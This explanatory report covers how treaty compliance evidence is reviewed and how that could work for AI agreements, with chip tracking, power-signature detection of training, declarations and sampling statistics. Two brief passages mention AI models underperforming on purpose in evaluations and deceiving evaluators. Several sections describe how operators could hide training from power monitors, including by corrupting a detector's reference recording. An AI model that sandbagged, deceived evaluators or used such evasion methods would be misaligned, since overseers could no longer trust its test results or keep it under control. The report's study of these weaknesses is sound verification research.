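# How Monitoring Evidence Is Reviewed for Compliance, and How to Design Such Review for AI Agreements

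## What compliance review is and why the volume of evidence matters

Compliance review is the procedure by which the parties to an agreement determine whether one of them has broken the rules. It begins with monitoring evidence, which means any record, measurement, image or testimony that bears on the question, and leads to a decision that governments can act on. Most procedures in use today come from treaties on weapons and the environment, and negotiators designed many of them when evidence was scarce and expensive to collect. Evidence is now plentiful and costs less to collect. Governments have also started to discuss agreements on artificial intelligence, for which the evidence would be largely digital records that accumulate faster than people can read them.

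### From a measurement to a decision

Suppose a state has joined a ban on underground nuclear explosions, and a seismometer across the border records a tremor from its territory. Collecting that record is monitoring. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test produced a similar record at a station 371 kilometres away, which measured a magnitude 4.3 tremor and a peak ground speed of 9.7 millionths of a metre per second.

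Analysts then estimate what caused it. In JASON's *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data for Treaty Verification* (2014), a study by a panel of scientists who advise the US government, the size of a blast follows from the magnitude of the tremor by an approximate rule:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the explosion's energy in kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A magnitude of 4.3 gives about 0.6 kilotons.

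Analysts have to qualify that estimate before it becomes a finding, because the rule assumes a blast in hard rock that passes its full force into the ground. A bomb in a large cavity shakes the ground less, so a bigger device could have caused the same tremor. Ground motion also doesn't prove that an explosion was nuclear, so analysts look for radioactive traces. A finding is a technical conclusion with a stated level of confidence, for instance that an explosion of at least half a kiloton very probably took place at a certain spot. Verification usually means the work up to this point, which is collecting and checking evidence.

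States or a regulator then decide, in a separate step, whether the explosion broke the ban and what happens next. If the accused government answers that a mining company set off the blast, seismologists can test that claim, but they have no authority to say what the treaty permits. Most treaties therefore allow questions to the accused party, and sometimes an inspection, before any ruling. The last step is the response. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of the weapons treaties for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes responses ranging from offering the offender technical help to referring the case to the UN Security Council.

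Treaties differ in who decides whether a party has complied. In the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each state judged the other, relying heavily on its own satellites and remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons each have a permanent expert staff, called a secretariat, that reports to a council of states, which makes the decision. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a committee of parties looks into why a country has missed its targets and helps it return to compliance.

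None of these arrangements works on evidence alone. Revill and colleagues point out that a secretariat can help settle an accusation only if states regard it as impartial. They also stress the value of agreeing on procedures beforehand. Officials sometimes have to improvise for a new kind of case, but an improvised procedure is easier for the accused to attack, especially when relations are already bad.

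### Why the evidence has grown

In the late 1950s, seeing inside a closed country took a government programme. The United States flew U-2 aircraft over the Soviet Union, then launched CORONA, the first photo-reconnaissance satellite, and learned that the Soviet missile lead it had feared did not exist. The State Department and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency later asked the JASON panel whether public data could meet the demands of treaty verification. JASON compared the 2010s with the U-2 and CORONA period, with the difference that private citizens now held much of the new capacity to observe.

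The panel explains the growth mostly in economic terms. People almost always buy phones, home security systems and air-quality meters for reasons other than treaty monitoring, and the records come as a by-product. In Pasadena, California, the Community Seismic Network gave residents free motion sensors in return for connecting them to the network. The official monitoring system for the nuclear test ban has 170 seismic stations worldwide, so even a modest scheme like this can add many measuring points in the area it covers.

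Commercial satellites did the same for imagery. *Crowd-Sourcing the Treaty Verification Problem* (Aftergood, 2015), a commentary on the JASON study, cites Natanz in Iran as the early landmark. In December 2002 a private institute in Washington published commercial satellite pictures of the site and correctly identified it as a uranium enrichment plant. Digital communication also leaves traces, even when nobody meant to record anything. Observers in the United States first noticed the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake as a jump in text messages from China, before the seismic waves had reached American instruments.

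The JASON study is twelve years old, and the sensors it discusses are those of the iPhone 5. But its central expectation has held up, because it depended on falling prices and people's ordinary habits rather than on any government deciding to collect more data.

### Why more data does not bring more judgements

A calculation in the same study shows how much data can go into a single answer. If N sensors measure the same tremor and each has its own random error, averaging their readings improves the ratio of signal to sensor noise by the square root of N. On that basis, JASON calculated that detecting a one-kiloton explosion from 370 kilometres would take one scientific seismometer (around $10,000), ten hobbyist sensors ($140 each) or 400 iPhone 5s.

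The phone figure looks too low. The panel listed the phone's sensor as twenty times noisier than the hobbyist's, so by the square-root rule 400 phones match only one hobbyist sensor, and it would take about 4,000 to match ten. Either way, reviewers would need hundreds or thousands of data streams to answer one question that they could answer with a single good instrument. The extra data does not multiply the number of findings, but it is useful where no good instrument is nearby or where a state distrusts the instrument's owner.

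Averaging also works only when the errors are independent, and on social media they often are not. A thousand people who repost one photograph have supplied one piece of evidence. In a passage that Aftergood quotes, the JASON panel called it "key" to confirm that two or more sources are independent, and warned that eyewitnesses are unreliable and that some material is planted to deceive. Checking for these problems takes more work as the volume of evidence grows.

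The shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 shows that open data can provide leads quickly but can also be wrong. Within minutes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency found a post in which pro-Russian separatists claimed to have brought down an aircraft. The post was an excellent lead, but it described the aircraft as a Ukrainian military cargo plane, when it was an airliner with 298 people on board. A careful investigator would have wanted the post at once but would not have copied its contents into a finding. JASON similarly concluded that open data is useful for pointing investigators to a place or an event even before anyone has fully validated it.

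The problem is worse when violations are rare. Revill and colleagues observe that outright violations of the weapons treaties are uncommon, although each does great damage. Most additional records are therefore of compliant behavior. If one record in a thousand sets off an alert by chance, ten times as many records will bring ten times as many false alarms, while the number of real violations stays the same. Reviewers then spend more of their time on innocent events unless they have a good way to sort the alerts.

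Factors other than the quantity of evidence can also delay a judgement. Revill and colleagues write that judgements on an alleged violation depend on its gravity, who makes the allegation and how credible they are, the tools and resources for investigating it, and the political context. More data can strengthen an allegation and better tools can speed up an investigation, but neither will make a council of states willing to condemn a powerful member. JASON, though enthusiastic about sensors, also treated the choice of whether to act as a political one, which someone must make with no guarantee against a false alarm.

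### AI agreements in December 2026

No binding international agreement both limits frontier AI (the most capable current models) and has a body to verify compliance. The closest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted in May 2024. It is legally binding and open to countries outside Europe. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, it requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit the size or capability of models, and it has no inspectorate. The European Union has binding rules for AI companies and powers to enforce them, but these are the laws of one bloc.

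The General Assembly set up the UN's two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance tries to build agreement among countries (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither is an inspection agency. In a July opinion piece, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argued for a UN role modelled on the IAEA. He complained that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, and that no arrangement existed for evaluating training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Governments have agreed nothing since then that fills this gap. British and American government institutes do test frontier models, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

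Two texts from September 2026 come closest to the subject of compliance. The first is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Norway and Finland launched with 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders call for mandatory testing of models before release, with outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They also call for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

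The leaders do not name any threshold, and "enable verification" could mean an agency with its own inspectors or merely an office that helps governments check one another. Still, heads of government have put verification on the diplomatic agenda. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States and China were not among the first signatories, which The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* treats as the central difficulty. The two countries have instead discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

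The other text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", as the law firm's summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. The companies promise four layers of control:

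- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Of the steps in a compliance review, the Accord provides for monitoring and something like a finding, but it leaves the decision to the company. No government or other signatory has a right to see the auditor's report, and the signatories agreed on no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine similar models in different ways and reach conclusions that nobody can compare. The companies are to meet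 regularly to work out standards, which may reduce these differences. They also conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Diplomacy since October has produced more appeals than obligations. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. A reviewer would therefore have no standard to compare the evidence with, because no text specifies which decisions the agreement covers or how much human involvement is enough. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist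 regulation" of AI.

At a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", in a briefing carried by Global Issues. He described a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. In a message to the summit, President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Denying market access would be a real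 sanction, but someone would first have to judge which companies had kept to the principles.

Even the UN's role as a host for such talks is in dispute. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming that role for non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had objected. Objecting to the draft did not always mean opposing oversight, since the President of the European Commission had signed the September Call. The General Assembly's next informal meeting on AI is on 15 December, before a session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the power to enforce rules among the open questions.

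## The evidence an AI agreement would produce

Governments have not settled what an AI treaty would forbid, so researchers mostly work with one example: a ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computation. They count the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly from the research institute RAND, break the reviewer's task into four claims:

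- The models and outputs that a party has declared came from the computation it described.
- Those models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- The data centres that inspectors know about did nothing beyond the declared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting a violation of whichever of the four claims is hardest to check. Better records from declared data centres therefore do little good if reviewers cannot find hidden data centres.

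### Who produces the evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Company reports would accompany most of them, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 hardware methods from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and the maturity ratings below follow those grades where possible.

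| Evidence | Who produces it | Claim it can support | Usual errors | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and sales records | Chip makers, sellers, owners, customs offices | How many chips a party owns, and where they are | Smuggling, resale, chips rented abroad | In use for export controls, with large gaps |
| Power and heat readings | Utilities, or a verifier's own meters and probes | A site runs many chips; the chips are training a model | Other loads with a similar rhythm; disguised training | Coarse readings usable now; detection of training tried on single chips and in simulation |
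| Network traffic | Devices that tap data-centre cables | Declared work accounts for all the data that moved | Tampered taps, cables that bypass them | Designs |
| Usage records made by chips | Counters or security processors in the chip | How much a chip computed, and on what | Altered firmware, stolen keys, untrusted suppliers | Simple counters exist; tamper-resistant ones are years away |
| Reruns of declared workloads | A verifier, on a computer that both sides trust | The declared run produced the declared model | Small random differences between runs; faked code or data | Awaits a mutually trusted computer |
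| Satellite images | States and commercial operators | A large data centre stands at a certain place | Small or disguised sites | In use; dependable above about 10 megawatts |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Employees | Any claim that an employee has knowledge of | Lies, loyalty, fear, partial knowledge | Available now; effectiveness uncertain |
| Model evaluations | Developers, outside testers, government institutes | What a model did in a test | Wrong model tested; model underperforms on purpose | In use, but the methods are young |

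### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for data centres. Very few firms can make advanced chips, so there are few producers to monitor. Data centres are harder to find because a buyer can spread the chips over many small buildings that train a model together.

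Sales records already identify the owners of most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the company that owns them. They expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Finding where the chips are is much harder than finding who owns them, and Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings.

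An accurate inventory can also mislead. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes two American accusations. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and he pleaded not guilty. A White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using such chips remotely, through Thailand. A complete sales ledger could expose smuggling of the first kind, but it would correctly list chips in Thailand without showing who was using them. To find that out, reviewers need records of which customers a cloud company serves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates audits of such records as "novel" and live video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established.

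Satellite images help identify the largest sites by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

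One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. They do not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately concealed.

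### Establishing what the chips did

Training an AI model makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the supply line and wrote a program that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

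They then tested eight ways of hiding training from the program. Only extreme variation in the work per cycle succeeded, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, varying the work this much took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. All of the power data was synthetic. The program also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle will set it off.

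Probes on individual chips give finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier could tell training apart from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings. It learned from labelled examples, so it could miss a disguise that those examples didn't include.

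*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided that problem by recording the chip's supply current while it ran its declared work, then raising an alarm at anything that looked different. On one H200, the method detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the reference recording. An operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording calibrates the alarm to treat that training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with openly run training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of those samples.

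In April, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The autumn studies have begun to report them, but only from a simulation and from single chips. Kimpson's chip ran a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

Power readings can show that a chip was training, but not which model or on what data. Network traffic could help to identify both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. To keep the work manageable, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking only a random sample of such records,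 in rooms with no outside connection. A match would show that the declaration was complete, but not that the declared work was permitted.

Chips could also keep the records themselves. The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. He cites an estimate that developing proper meters would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years.

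In a rerun, the verifier takes the operator's code, data and a saved intermediate version of the model, repeats a stretch of the training and compares the results. Reruns check only the work an operator declares. To cover undeclared work, researchers propose compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the hours the chips could have worked, subtract the verified hours, and check whether the remaining hours would be enough to commit a violation.

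### Baker's six layers

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. Three use hardware: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, would address all four claims on its own. They treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements, because these are less robust.

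Six layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each one misses half of all violations. If their failures are independent, the chance that all six miss the same violation is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. If a single flaw disables the three hardware layers together, they count as one layer, and the chance rises to (1/2)^4, or about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a layer would fail against a determined state.

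The scheme's layers are partly independent. A government that tampered with its chips could falsify their usage records, but it would still have to falsify the readings from a meter on the power cable and keep its engineers quiet. But two layers can share a weakness that isn't obvious from their names. For example, a false declaration can mislead both a sensor check that compares power use with it and an interviewer who starts from it.

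Researchers disagree about how well the human layers work. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues say the result depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might talk, but a small one may need only a handful. Their caution matters because a state could set up the human layers soonest, and the hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances.

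### How much a small cluster can compute

A small project can still be a serious violation if the treaty sets a low limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

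Nvidia's chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, an eight-bit number format that gives up precision for speed. Assuming that training uses half of that peak, the permitted cluster delivers:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, an unmonitored cluster of legal size could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

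The two years a single cluster would need is a reasonable safeguard, but the protection is much weaker if several clusters work together. Eight clusters, with a total of 128 chips worth about $4 million, would need 91 days if the slower links between sites caused no delay. A shipping container with 100 H100s would need 117 days, and it is too small for satellite images to help detect it.

Compute accounting has the same problem inside monitored buildings. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 98% of them, the other 14,400 are enough for about 5 × 10²² FLOP, five times the threshold for monitoring. Very few physical measurements of a busy industrial site are accurate to 2%. Baker and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting their scheme to thousands of chips working for several months, and they acknowledge that small uses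 could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

The threshold negotiators choose affects which evidence will be useful. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need more than three years to reach that limit. Satellite images could therefore help a good deal in policing a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but very little in policing one at 10²⁴.

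### What compute evidence cannot settle

Even a perfect count of FLOP does not directly measure how capable or dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so they set their limits low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Training either model would have broken the proposed ban, though both were already in wide use.

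Developers keep finding algorithms that get the same performance from less training computation, which widens the gap between computation and ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a legal run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁴, more than either of those models used, but the monitoring evidence would look the same as before. Developers can also improve an existing model with comparatively little computation, by fine-tuning it or through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

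The parties to a treaty can respond by lowering the threshold, but then they have to find smaller clusters, for which the evidence is worst. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. Power meters can't detect a new algorithm, so reviewers would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with that rule.

Model evaluations test ability directly, but the tester has to confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer actually uses. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is guidance rather than law, lists models that deceive evaluators among its risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Neither Chinese nor American rules give an independent evaluator continuing access while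 a company trains a model, according to the same article. An outsider who tests only the finished product is less likely to notice that an ability has disappeared suspiciously between versions.

A failed test is better evidence than a passed one. A model that designs a working cyberattack during an evaluation has that ability, but if it doesn't produce one, the reviewer still has to consider whether the test was too easy to evade or badly designed.

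### Whether the technology is ready

In September, President Trump's adviser David Sacks argued against an agreement with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Ansari's ratings lend some support to his claim about verification, since the methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters and cryptographic proof of training, are the least developed.

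The main technical reports agree with Sacks more about the present than about the future. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. That work would include special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked and trust. They think states could already verify some other agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of those solutions have not been built.

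*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) divides verification into three kinds, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, reruns and cryptographic checks under proof, and network taps or secure chips under infrastructure. The paper's Chinese and Western authors treat the three as complementary and say the methods vary in maturity. They also want the two countries to develop methods in ways that both can trust. This is a sensible priority, since a device that only one side has tested will not convince the other.

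Developers of verification tools also need to know what to build. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, one such developer asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they argue that a state can often admit inspectors where no remote or automatic check exists. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, with no new technology. They could also limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a model together. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if doubts persist, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off.

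This reply works well for the number and location of chips, but less well for what they compute. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside. One such group could, by the arithmetic above, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without using the slow links. The cable limit would help enforce a much higher threshold, but not the one Scher and his colleagues later proposed.

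An inspector also can't tell what a chip is doing by looking at it. Someone has to examine the code or rerun the work, and reruns need mutually trusted computers, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Access improves some of the new methods. For example, the most serious weakness of Kimpson's alarm is that it needs a genuine recording of permitted work, and inspectors would remove that weakness if they controlled what ran during the recording. But inspectors can visit only the places they know about, and the missing million chips may be somewhere else.

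Governments also have to negotiate physical access, and may refuse it for fear of spying. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have had to settle the doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

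## Regular reporting by states and companies

Inspectors who count 40 missiles at a base learn little unless they know how many the owner reported. Most agreements therefore start with declarations, which are a party's own formal reports of what it holds or does. A party can lie in a declaration, but it then commits itself to a statement that a satellite image or an inspector may later contradict. A duty to declare also makes concealment itself a violation, so inspectors who find an undeclared missile don't have to prove that the total exceeds the treaty's limit.

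### Reporting under New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each government sent the other full data, including the number and location of its weapons, and it sent notifications of changes between these exchanges. There were 43 types of notification, including those for movements, test flights and new kinds of weapon, according to *The New START Treaty*, a set of U.S. State Department briefing slides.

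Under New START, every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, a government had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, and the parties updated a shared database whenever a weapon moved between sites. Inspectors could compare the identifiers at a base with the list for that base. A government hiding extra missiles would have had to keep them away from every declared site.

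By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about six notifications a day over twelve years. A small staff can read that many. A data centre with 1,000 AI chips that filed one record per chip per hour would produce 25,449 records in just over a day.

*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes how the system broke down in stages. Inspections had been on hold since March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States announced a new inspection in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, complaining that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The treaty's joint commission stopped meeting that autumn. President Putin announced the suspension of Russia's participation on 21 February 2023, and a week later Russia stopped sending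 data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own data update, and from June it withheld notifications too. American officials described these steps as lawful countermeasures to bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia did not return to compliance, and each side had less information about the other.

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence, even without further declarations, that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and the United States could not determine whether it had. Satellites and other remote sensors could not supply all the information that declarations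 and inspections had provided. According to the report, renewed reporting and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty either.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, the Kremlin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* predicts that without regular data exchange, planners in both countries will rely more on worst-case assumptions about each other's forces.

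### Annual declarations of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI in that much of the information belongs to private companies. Chemical firms report to their own government, which sends a national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These declarations cover ordinary industrial plants whose products or raw materials could also help make weapons.

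After an initial declaration, each state with activities to report files two kinds of annual declaration. One describes the activities it expects in the coming year, and the other, due by 31 March, describes what happened in the past year. Reviewers can therefore compare a plant's plans with its reported output and ask about specific differences. A difference is not in itself a violation, since demand for a chemical may have fallen.

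### How reviewers check a declaration

Suppose an AI treaty required companies to declare their chips, and one company declared 10,000 of them at two sites. Reviewers would first check that the declaration is complete, looking for a blank field, a missing month, or a site that was listed last year but is now left out without explanation. Software can do most of this work if every company uses the same form.

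Next they would check whether the figures agree with one another. If the company had 8,000 chips at the start of the year, bought 3,000 and scrapped 500, it should have 10,500 at the end. It has declared 10,000, so 500 are unaccounted for. A company that lies carefully can pass both checks, because they use only its own figures.

A state or company has less control over its trading partner's report than over its own. If a chip maker reports delivering 3,400 chips to a company that reports receiving 3,000, one of them is wrong or they have counted differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention produces many pairs of reports that can be compared this way, because exporting and importing states both declare their trade in certain chemicals. Some mismatches are innocent, such as when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two reports count it in different years. To hide a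 sale completely, the buyer and seller would have to falsify their reports in the same way.

Finally, inspectors compare the declaration with the actual objects. At a New START missile base, they first received a briefing on the number of warheads on each deployed missile, then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, but the covers had to leave the number visible. The host had to give its figures before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose, so it could not correct only the figure they were about to check.

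### How many records to check

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they take a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, a single random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent checks find at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the collection barely matters once it is large, so 300 checks work about as well on a million records as on a hundred thousand. This makes sampling attractive for digital evidence. In a small collection, the chance is slightly higher because inspectors don't check the same record twice. If 10 of 1,000 records are false, 300 checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

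The formula assumes that the party cannot predict or influence the choice of records, and cannot alter them after the choice. It also assumes that a reviewer who checks a false record will recognise it as false. This last assumption is the most doubtful one for AI. An inspector can count warheads under a cover, but a record that labels a training run as ordinary customer use may look perfectly normal. If a reviewer recognises only a fraction r of the false records, the formula becomes:

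P = 1 − (1 − r × f)^n

If reviewers recognise only half of the false records they examine, the 300 checks have a 78% chance of succeeding instead of 95%, and getting back to 95% takes about 600 checks. If they recognise one in ten, the chance with 300 checks falls to 26%. If the forgeries deceive them every time, a larger sample will not help. It may then be better to spend money on better checks, such as rerunning part of the declared work, than on more of them.

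New START allowed each side to count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. If a tenth of a country's missiles had carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If only one missile in a hundred had carried them, the chance would have been about 10%. These figures are rough because inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile, but the inspections were probably much better at exposing widespread cheating than a few extra warheads. The State Department also valued the inspections as a deterrent, since a government considering a false declaration had to consider the risk of being caught.

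The chance of finding a violation also depends on what inspectors sample. Suppose a data centre files 10,000 job records and one of them conceals a forbidden training run. A random sample of 300 jobs has only a 3% chance of including it. But if that run used 1% of all the chip-hours, inspectors who sample 300 chip-hours at random and check the job running in each have a 95% chance of reaching it. Under a treaty that limits computation, inspectors should therefore sample by computation, so that large jobs are more likely to be checked than small ones. Neither method will detect work on undeclared chips.

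### Late, missing and wrong reports

Treaty bodies usually handle a late report as an administrative problem. In 2007 the OPCW's governing council asked all member states to meet their obligations on annual declarations, and the secretariat still reports regularly on who files on time, as in the *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). Being listed as late does a government little harm, but it prompts a reminder before the gap in the data grows.

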